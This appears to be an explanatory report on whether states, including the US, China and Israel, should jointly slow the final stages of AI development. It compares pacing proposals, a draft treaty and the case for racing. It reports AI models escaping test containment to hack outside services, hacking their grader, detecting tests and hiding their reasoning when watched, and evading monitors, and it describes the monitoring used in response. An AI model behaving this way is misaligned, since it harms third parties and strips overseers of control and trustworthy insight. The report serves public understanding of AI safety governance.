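# International agreement on care in the final stages of AI development, with China and Israel among the developers

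## What the final stages are and who is developing AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly American, build these models, and several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would go beyond AGI and be far more capable than humans in nearly all fields. Some of these companies' leaders now believe that the last steps towards such systems need more care than competition allows, and that no company or country can take that care alone. If they are right, governments would have to agree on it, certainly those of the United States and China, and perhaps those of smaller developers such as Israel. Opinion is roughly divided over whether states should slow down together, stay ahead of rivals or deter them, or compete within a few agreed safeguards.

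The definition of AGI is unsettled. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch briefing for the model GPT-6 Astra by welcoming his audience to the "AGI era", yet he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The newsletter Tech Trenches, which took these remarks from an Axios report, objected in *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) that the launch materials left out OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks, which covers 44 occupations. Countries that signed an agreement due to start "at AGI" would disagree from the outset about whether AGI had already been reached.

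The danger behind most calls for extra care is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. Alignment researchers try to prevent this by making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight.

### Late-stage development in the OpenAI Charter

The "final stages" are the period just before and during the arrival of AGI or superintelligence, including the time when AI systems come to do AI research themselves. OpenAI's Charter contains an early version of the idea. In it, the company said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The parties would settle the details case by case, but a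 typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In a later post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI listed this clause and a cap on shareholders' returns among the features of its structure meant to keep its incentives sound.

The clause has gaps as a template for an agreement. Its trigger is a forecast that outsiders would struggle to check, and OpenAI alone would judge whether the other project shared its values. It also does not help with a rival that OpenAI does not trust, which is the hard case between the United States and China.

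OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, including the clause promising to stop competing, but it is doubtful that the clause still guides the company. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), who heads OpenAI, set out five principles for the company and left the promise out. He wrote instead that he expects periods in which OpenAI must work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before it goes further, but he did not say what would trigger such a period. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the guide to its work. A government would therefore be unwise to plan around the clause.

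### Why this period might need more care

Engineers usually repair software after release, when users run into a fault. This method fails if nobody can undo the first serious error. An AI system that escaped its operators' control might copy itself to other machines or interfere with attempts to shut it down. OpenAI accepted this reasoning in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which argued that "we can't just be reactive" because superintelligence might pose an existential risk, and that the same is true of nuclear energy and synthetic biology.

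*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that some of their models had got into outside companies' systems during security tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

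Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he worries about the same behaviour in stronger models. He estimated in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The forecast is a personal judgement, and better containment could prove it wrong. But for July's events to lead to his scenario, capability would only have to grow faster than alignment, and he thinks it is.

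His reason is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. A model that helps researchers write code and run experiments lets them build the next model sooner, and that model helps more, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The staff who must understand and check each new model do not speed up in the same way unless they also hand part of the checking to AI. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026. METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, put Anthropic's progress at about twice the pace of a year earlier, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026). But Amodei also says that current systems cannot yet build their successors independently, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026).

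Developers' main ways of checking models may also become less reliable just as developers come to rely on them most. A capable model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. For this reason, Amodei lists better testing among the uses of a slower pace, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. The agents in the Hugging Face case tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but Brockman has warned that this will become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

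Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Researchers would therefore have learned little from them about dangerous models. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a month of delay is most useful in the fairly narrow window when models are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet capable of irreparable harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". He still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

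### The view that there is no last phase

The case against singling out a final stage is that AI capability arrives in steps, and society learns to handle each step by living with it. Altman's April principles rest on this idea. OpenAI calls it iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching what happens, adjusting, and then releasing a stronger one. Altman cites GPT-2, an early language model whose parameters OpenAI hesitated to publish for fear of the consequences, a worry he now calls misplaced. If developers misjudged the danger then, they could also misjudge where the "last" stage begins, and a special regime would come too early or too late.

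The objection is strong against any plan that depends on a single date, but weaker against the call for more care. Iterative deployment works only while mistakes stay small enough to learn from, and it assumes that the danger begins at release. The Hugging Face attack happened before release, during internal testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

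Altman's position has since shifted somewhat. He said in November that it would be "very bad" if companies and the world treated the next four years like the last four. That month he and Brockman also wrote, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a passage that Mint quoted in *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This proposal still doesn't identify a final stage, but in practice developers would face much the same requirements as under a theory of final stages, since the requirements would be heaviest at the highest thresholds.

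### What care consists of

The simplest form of care is to delay releasing a finished product. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of similar doubts. But delaying release does not address accidents inside the company, and most of the newer measures apply earlier, during training and testing.

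Containment comes first among these. After the July attack, OpenAI required stronger isolation for any task in which a model runs its own code, and cut more of its research systems off from the internet. It also extended its monitoring, so detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (the fragment of text a model produces at each step) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

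Developers can also slow the training itself. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Before restarting on 1 October, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some succeeded and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used.

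Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company also adopted a trial rule of waiting 14 days before anyone may use a newly trained model to research the next one. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The wait is meant to slow the loop of self-improvement at the point where a new model would enter it.

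The last element is outside evaluators, whom Amodei proposes to embed in companies with access like that of employees, much as some banking regulators place supervisors inside banks. They could then examine the training process as well as the finished model. A pilot review at OpenAI shows why a developer's own assurances may not be enough. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

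Some critics think this falls well short. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. But he objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that good operations and moderate caution will also suffice for superintelligence, and that Anthropic draws others into the race by competing in it. Developers, for their part, complain that taking care puts them at a disadvantage when rivals may not be doing the same. OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

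### Who develops frontier AI

The United States leads AI development, with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has called for international coordination as AGI approaches. China is the main rival, with developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Chinese companies publish many of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

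Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, while the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* similarly says that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, the processing used to train and run AI, but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. Both estimates come from Anthropic, which campaigns for export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, and so has an interest in presenting the American lead as real but easy to lose. A single figure also doesn't show that a laboratory can trail in general ability and still be close in a narrower skill such as hacking.

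Even so, the figure helps show how much one side could slow down alone. Anthropic's six-week delay is between an eighth and a quarter of the gap, so American companies could all delay that long without falling behind China. Amodei hopes for more, an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability. If the Americans alone slowed down by that much, they would use up their entire lead on his numbers. China would have to slow down too, or the United States would have to widen the gap first.

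Other countries hold parts of the supply chain but have no leading model of their own. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI computation. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on those chips. Gulf states offer money and energy for data centres. Israel's main strength is its engineers. Nvidia, the dominant designer of accelerators, bought the Israeli networking company Mellanox in 2020 and develops much of its networking technology in Israel. The country has a national AI plan and a busy start-up sector, but no Israeli company has trained a model that competes with the best American or Chinese ones.

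## The case for slowing down together

People who want states to slow AI development together disagree about how far to go. Some ask governments only to prepare the means to slow down, in case it becomes necessary. At the other extreme, a group of researchers has drafted a treaty in which states would stop developing more capable general models, possibly for decades.

### Hassabis and a CERN for AGI

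Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants scientists to work together on the final stages of AI development. In a January 2026 interview, apparently with Bloomberg, he proposed an international institution modelled on CERN, the laboratory near Geneva where European states share particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. According to Stellar Moments, which summarised the interview, philosophers, social scientists and economists would work there alongside the engineers and consider what humanity wants from the technology. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Hassabis said that after AGI arrives "we would be in uncharted territory".

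Hassabis said in January that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards (quoted in New Savanna, 2026). Minimum standards are safety requirements that every participating state would impose on its own developers. He conceded that international cooperation is "a little bit tricky at the moment". Until it improves, he would rely on cooperation between the heads of the leading laboratories, and he says he is on good terms with nearly all of them.

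CERN is an imperfect model for a joint AGI laboratory. Physicists at CERN publish results that have little military or commercial value, while states in a joint AGI laboratory would be sharing a technology with a great deal of both. CERN's members may also build rival machines at home. A joint laboratory would slow nobody down unless its members also restrained their own companies, so any slowdown would depend mostly on the minimum standards.

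A less friendly objection, on the blog New Savanna, was that this is easy for Hassabis to say because nobody expects all the other players to agree soon. That is fair, since a company that will pause only when the whole world does can expect to carry on. But in July Hassabis published a plan that needs fewer participants. He wanted the United States to set up a watchdog that would screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would share new models with it 30 days before launch, Semafor reported. The American government could create the watchdog without waiting for anyone else. However, the watchdog would have no authority over DeepSeek or Alibaba, so by Hassabis's own argument in January it could only be a start.

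### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The first 1,134 signatories came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, who was formerly at OpenAI.

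They wrote that companies, governments and the public "may need the option to buy time" so that security and supervision can catch up with new dangers (quoted in Reece, 2026). They also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They therefore made the modest request that the US government support an international effort to develop such tools for automated AI development.

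The signatories did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. Zvi Mowshowitz would go further himself, but in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* he also read the letter as a request to prepare for later coordination without changing pace now. Someone could sign it while doubting that a slowdown will ever be necessary, so the number of signatures is only weak evidence that insiders would use the option to slow down, though it is good evidence that many want it. Fortune suggested that the signatories may have kept their language vague because of the regulatory climate. Anthropic had recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities.

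The employees turned to the government because their companies cannot easily slow down one at a time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. Anthropic extended the point to countries, writing in a report quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations that a meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries".

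IFP, a Washington think tank, has since recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures, so that each side could check on the other. Neither government would have to commit to a slowdown in advance. This preparation is probably worthwhile even to those who doubt the danger, since negotiators could hardly produce guidelines and inspection methods in the few weeks a crisis might leave them.

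### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei went beyond the letter he had signed by asking for a slowdown. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He said this does not mean halting training.

Amodei's plan starts with the embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic promised to admit without waiting for its rivals. The rest of the plan depends on them, because companies are unlikely to hold back for long with only each other's word to rely on. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to grant a waiver, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Finally, the United States and other democracies would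 try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons at the bottom to a full pause at the top. The second-highest is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether the AI inside is training its own successor or answering users' questions.

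According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for companies to work on more careful operations, alignment, better testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). To keep China from overtaking in the meantime, he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

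Amodei is asking the United States to slow down and to widen its lead at the same time, and The New Indian Express thinks he leaves this tension unresolved. An American planner would see no contradiction, since a country with a longer lead can slow down more. The package probably looks different in Beijing, because China would accept limits on its own development while the United States kept it short of chips. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. The first Chinese reactions support him. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei's choice of words probably did not help. In a Straits Times letter, *Anthropic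 CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser pointed out that he had called China "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential", and that it was unrealistic to expect the Chinese to negotiate after that.

Amodei's rivals at home were friendlier. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said that this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access. Musk, who heads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Altman committed only to the evaluator access, which a company can grant by itself, and Musk committed to nothing. President Trump said that "whoever wins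 AI wins" and rejected the slowdown, which would require his government to grant the antitrust waiver and negotiate with China.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, least of all guided by a company that is winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would indeed benefit Anthropic. This is a good reason not to let Amodei write the rules, but it does not show that he is wrong about the danger.

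By November Amodei had turned to domestic law. His second essay proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He restated the step on China, combined with firm export controls, and praised the White House for agreeing on an incident hotline with Beijing, but Congress could enact most of what he now asks for without any foreign government's consent.

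### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

That shift is one of Eli Lifland's main complaints in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland, a member of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he thinks an international agreement is likely to be necessary.

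Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that it is serious, and then "try very hard" to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. Unlike Amodei, who would keep the pressure on China while slowing down at home, Lifland would make a concession first in the hope that China reciprocates. The pause is reversible, which limits the damage if he has misjudged Beijing, though the United States would not get back the months it had spent waiting.

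Others want a ban without any such sequence. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and over 50,000 people signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such a ban would require. Its authors belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its view that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on an Executive Council, which could admit other powers later. The council would be small so that it could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions.

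The draft's central restriction is on compute, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. States would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring. Anyone could do smaller runs freely. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would forbid training a new model with more than a quarter of that compute. People could go on using existing models. The limit is cautious because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and negotiators are expected to adjust it.

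Limits on training are hard to enforce if states do not know where the chips are. The coalition would therefore locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and move large concentrations into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s elsewhere, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running at half capacity performs roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Sixteen of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so the owner of a small private cluster could evade the approval rule fairly easily. A prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years, and the owner would probably do better to wait for an improved training method.

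The draft limits research because methods keep improving, and these limits are its most contentious part. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take 10²² and no longer be supervised at all. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required compute by a factor of about seven, roughly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues would therefore have states ban research that makes general models more capable or would help anyone evade the treaty's checks. They would still allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They believe the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and states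 could interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers.

They dislike this provision themselves but call it necessary. Their reasoning is hard to fault if the halt is meant to last decades. A slowdown of a year or two would not need the provision, because the thresholds would become only a few times weaker in that time.

Members would first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. If a state still worked towards superintelligence, or if a member cheated, the others could use diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, then escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. This wording appears to allow sabotage or military force. The coalition would lift the restrictions only when the danger had passed. Possible conditions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and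 a globally monitored project that could proceed with care.

Writing in 2025, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready for this, so they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding restrictions as political will grows. Arms control has often developed this way. But a gradual start is hard to reconcile with their own warning against waiting. They want a halt before anyone trains a model that could automate much of AI research, because after that states would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which would require far more intrusive inspection. If Amodei is right that AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer of 2026, the early stages of their plan may last longer than the period in which controlling training alone would be enough.

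Proponents of slowing down together acknowledge the costs. The world would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would give up its technological lead. American companies could keep their existing models but could no longer use their advantage in chips and talent to build better ones. Inspectors might also expose sensitive information, a serious risk for companies whose value lies partly in their training methods and for governments that use the same data centres. A state that tracks chips, supervises training and questions researchers also acquires powers it could abuse.

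They answer this last point by arguing that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. This persuades only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who thinks it is far off would be accepting a real increase in state power in exchange for protection against a remote danger.

### The shared argument

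Most of these proposals rest on the same reasoning. The final stages of AI development carry a risk of catastrophe, and more time would reduce it. A country that slows down alone gives the lead to a rival without gaining the world any time, so countries must slow down together.

Advocates rely mainly on expert judgement to estimate the risk. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%. Nobody can test such numbers against past cases, but the argument does not depend on precise estimates, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries already act on risks hundreds of times smaller. The probability does have to be more than negligible,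 because delay also harms people. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Chinese leaders may accept that the danger exists and still see no reason to act now. Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies also work on recursive self-improvement but, having less computing power, believe takeoff is a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree. To these officials, a slowdown in 2026 would be a sacrifice for a distant problem, just when their companies are trying to catch up.

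### Whether added time would go to safety

OpenAI's pause in August is the best recent test of what extra time can achieve. The company used the weeks to tighten its security and run more safety tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. The tests produced useful knowledge. GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not establish whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

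OpenAI adopted a rule in 2025 that allows it to relax its own safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. A joint slowdown would remove that justification, but companies would still want to be ahead when it ended. They could spend the intervening months buying chips, collecting data and saving up ideas for their next training runs. Amodei's embedded evaluators might notice, but a limit on speed would not by itself require anyone to do safety research.

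The draft treaty deals with this better. States would ban the competing research and end the halt once alignment researchers had succeeded, so developers could not wait it out. But the halt might also leave those researchers without the systems they need to study. Scher and colleagues themselves expect that much harder alignment problems will appear only in more advanced systems, and Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on similar grounds. Today's models are more instructive than those of 2023, but nobody knows whether methods that work on them would also work on superintelligence.

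How much time researchers need depends largely on whether AI can do the alignment work. If it can, a year or two of slower progress might contain many years' worth of research. Scher and colleagues think relying on this is a gamble, because early AGI systems may not be clever enough to solve the problem, and those that are may not be trustworthy. They doubt that even five years would be enough. Even after accounting for the companies' plans to automate safety research, Lifland does not believe a solution is a year or two away. These are all judgements, and no one has measured how fast alignment is improving. Added time would probably help if governments tie it to specific safety work, but the evidence does not show that any particular length would be enough.

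### Whether slowing down alone transfers the lead

Slowing down alone may help rivals less than it first appears, because they rely partly on the leader's progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, assuming that China's progress continued at its present rate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions that assumption. It argues that Chinese laboratories benefit from American work by training on the answers of American models, copying proven efficiency gains, and learning from published research and sometimes from stolen secrets. It estimates that China is 6–7 months behind, and would be 13–14 months behind without these benefits.

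Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would gain less from following a slower leader. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. A cut in American compute would shrink the lead more, but the loss would be limited because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If a step took ten times as much, for example, a company that gave up half its compute would fall behind by only about a third of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would probably keep its lead in either case and could regulate even without an agreement with China.

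Holding back releases would reduce the lead least, but it would also do the least to prevent loss of control, because companies would continue to build and test stronger models internally, where the Hugging Face attack began. To reduce that danger they would have to slow development itself, which would use up more of the lead the longer it lasted. The United States could probably slow down alone for a few months and stay ahead. Amodei's year or two would use up most or all of the lead even if China could no longer follow, and the many years that Lifland wants are far longer than any estimate of the lead.

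An agreement between the United States and China would remove each country's nearest competitor but leave the others. Scher and colleagues expect that without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with both countries, probably within a couple of years.

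## The case for staying ahead, and for deterrence

If rivals catch up with any country that stops, a careful country might do better to get well ahead first. The Trump administration takes this view, and Amodei does too, with more conditions. Others doubt that a race or a treaty would stop a determined rival, and want states to threaten to sabotage any project that nears dominance.

### What the leader might gain

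*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects racing but sets out the case for it fairly. People who favour a race assume that AGI is feasible soon and that a country in sole control of it would have a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination". They also assume that every nation's security would then depend on who held it, and that at least one rival is racing or soon will be.

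AGI would bring military power by supplying labour. It could do most of the work people do now, including research, so a country with enough of it could improve its industry, science and weapons all at once. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines 100 million AI "geniuses" in a data centre, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture, 10 million on weapons research and so on. He thinks a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He puts American companies' current lead over China at six to twelve months. His comparison depends on AI speeding up its own progress so much that a short gap in time becomes a wide gap in capability.

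The argument is most persuasive on autocracy. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and sometimes these people refuse. A fully automated drone army might obey any order, and AI surveillance could work out the private details of every citizen's life. People inside such a country would struggle to overthrow its rulers, and so would outsiders if it also had a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 forecast reportedly had readers in Washington policy circles, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". But an elected government would also be tempted to use these tools. Amodei accepts this and wants the United States to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Without such limits, an American lead would be much less reassuring.

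A developer with a year's lead can also spend months on testing and still finish first, while one with a week's lead cannot. Supporters of racing add that alignment researchers need to study the strongest models, so the leading country would be the first to learn how to make them safe.

Finally, the leading country might get better terms in negotiations. A rival that thinks it can win has little reason to accept limits, but one that is falling behind and cannot buy the chips to catch up may settle for a share of the benefits. This works only if the rival expects to stay behind. A government that hopes to make its own advanced chips within a few years would do better to wait.

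### A coalition of democracies

Amodei first proposed a coalition of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Its members would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use their military superiority as a threat and a share in the benefits of AI as an incentive, until even their worst adversaries found it better to stop competing.

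Amodei's June 2026 version keeps the incentives and the penalties but no longer calls for scaling up quickly. Coalition members would share chips and equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries through tighter, coordinated export controls. They would also adopt compatible safety rules, defend each other against hostile AI and reject AI-powered repression. Amodei would start with democracies and later admit other countries willing to meet the coalition's standards. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

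China's leaders are unlikely to see this as an open invitation. They would have to give up methods of surveillance and control that they probably consider necessary, and until they did, the coalition would try to "contain and outcompete" them. Amodei's September proposal for a slowdown requires the same government's cooperation.

### The Trump administration's version

The Trump administration also wants to win, but it has said much less about what the lead is for. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in the title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

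Trump took this position in China on 19 November 2026, telling leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI." SI, short for "super intelligence", is his term for AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be very careful" with them, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Taken literally, his words rule out any treaty that slows development. They leave room for narrower arrangements with Xi Jinping. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks.

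The administration has its own coalition, Pax Silica, whose members cooperate on the AI supply chain. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The partners included Israel, Britain, Japan and India, but also Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. As monarchies, Qatar and the Emirates would not be among the founders of Amodei's coalition. But they have money and energy for data centres, which seems to matter more to the administration than how they are governed.

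### Export controls and the November rule

The United States can hold a rival back most easily by restricting its access to advanced AI chips. Engineers can change employers and anyone can copy software, but these chips are physical goods that very few companies can make, and those companies depend on American technology. A country with fewer of them trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer users. Amodei calls the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment a major contributor to the American lead.

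The controls required licences for exports to about 40 countries, and for sales anywhere to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But until November they had a large gap, because Chinese companies could still rent time on chips that somebody else owned. Chinese developers trained models this way in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand.

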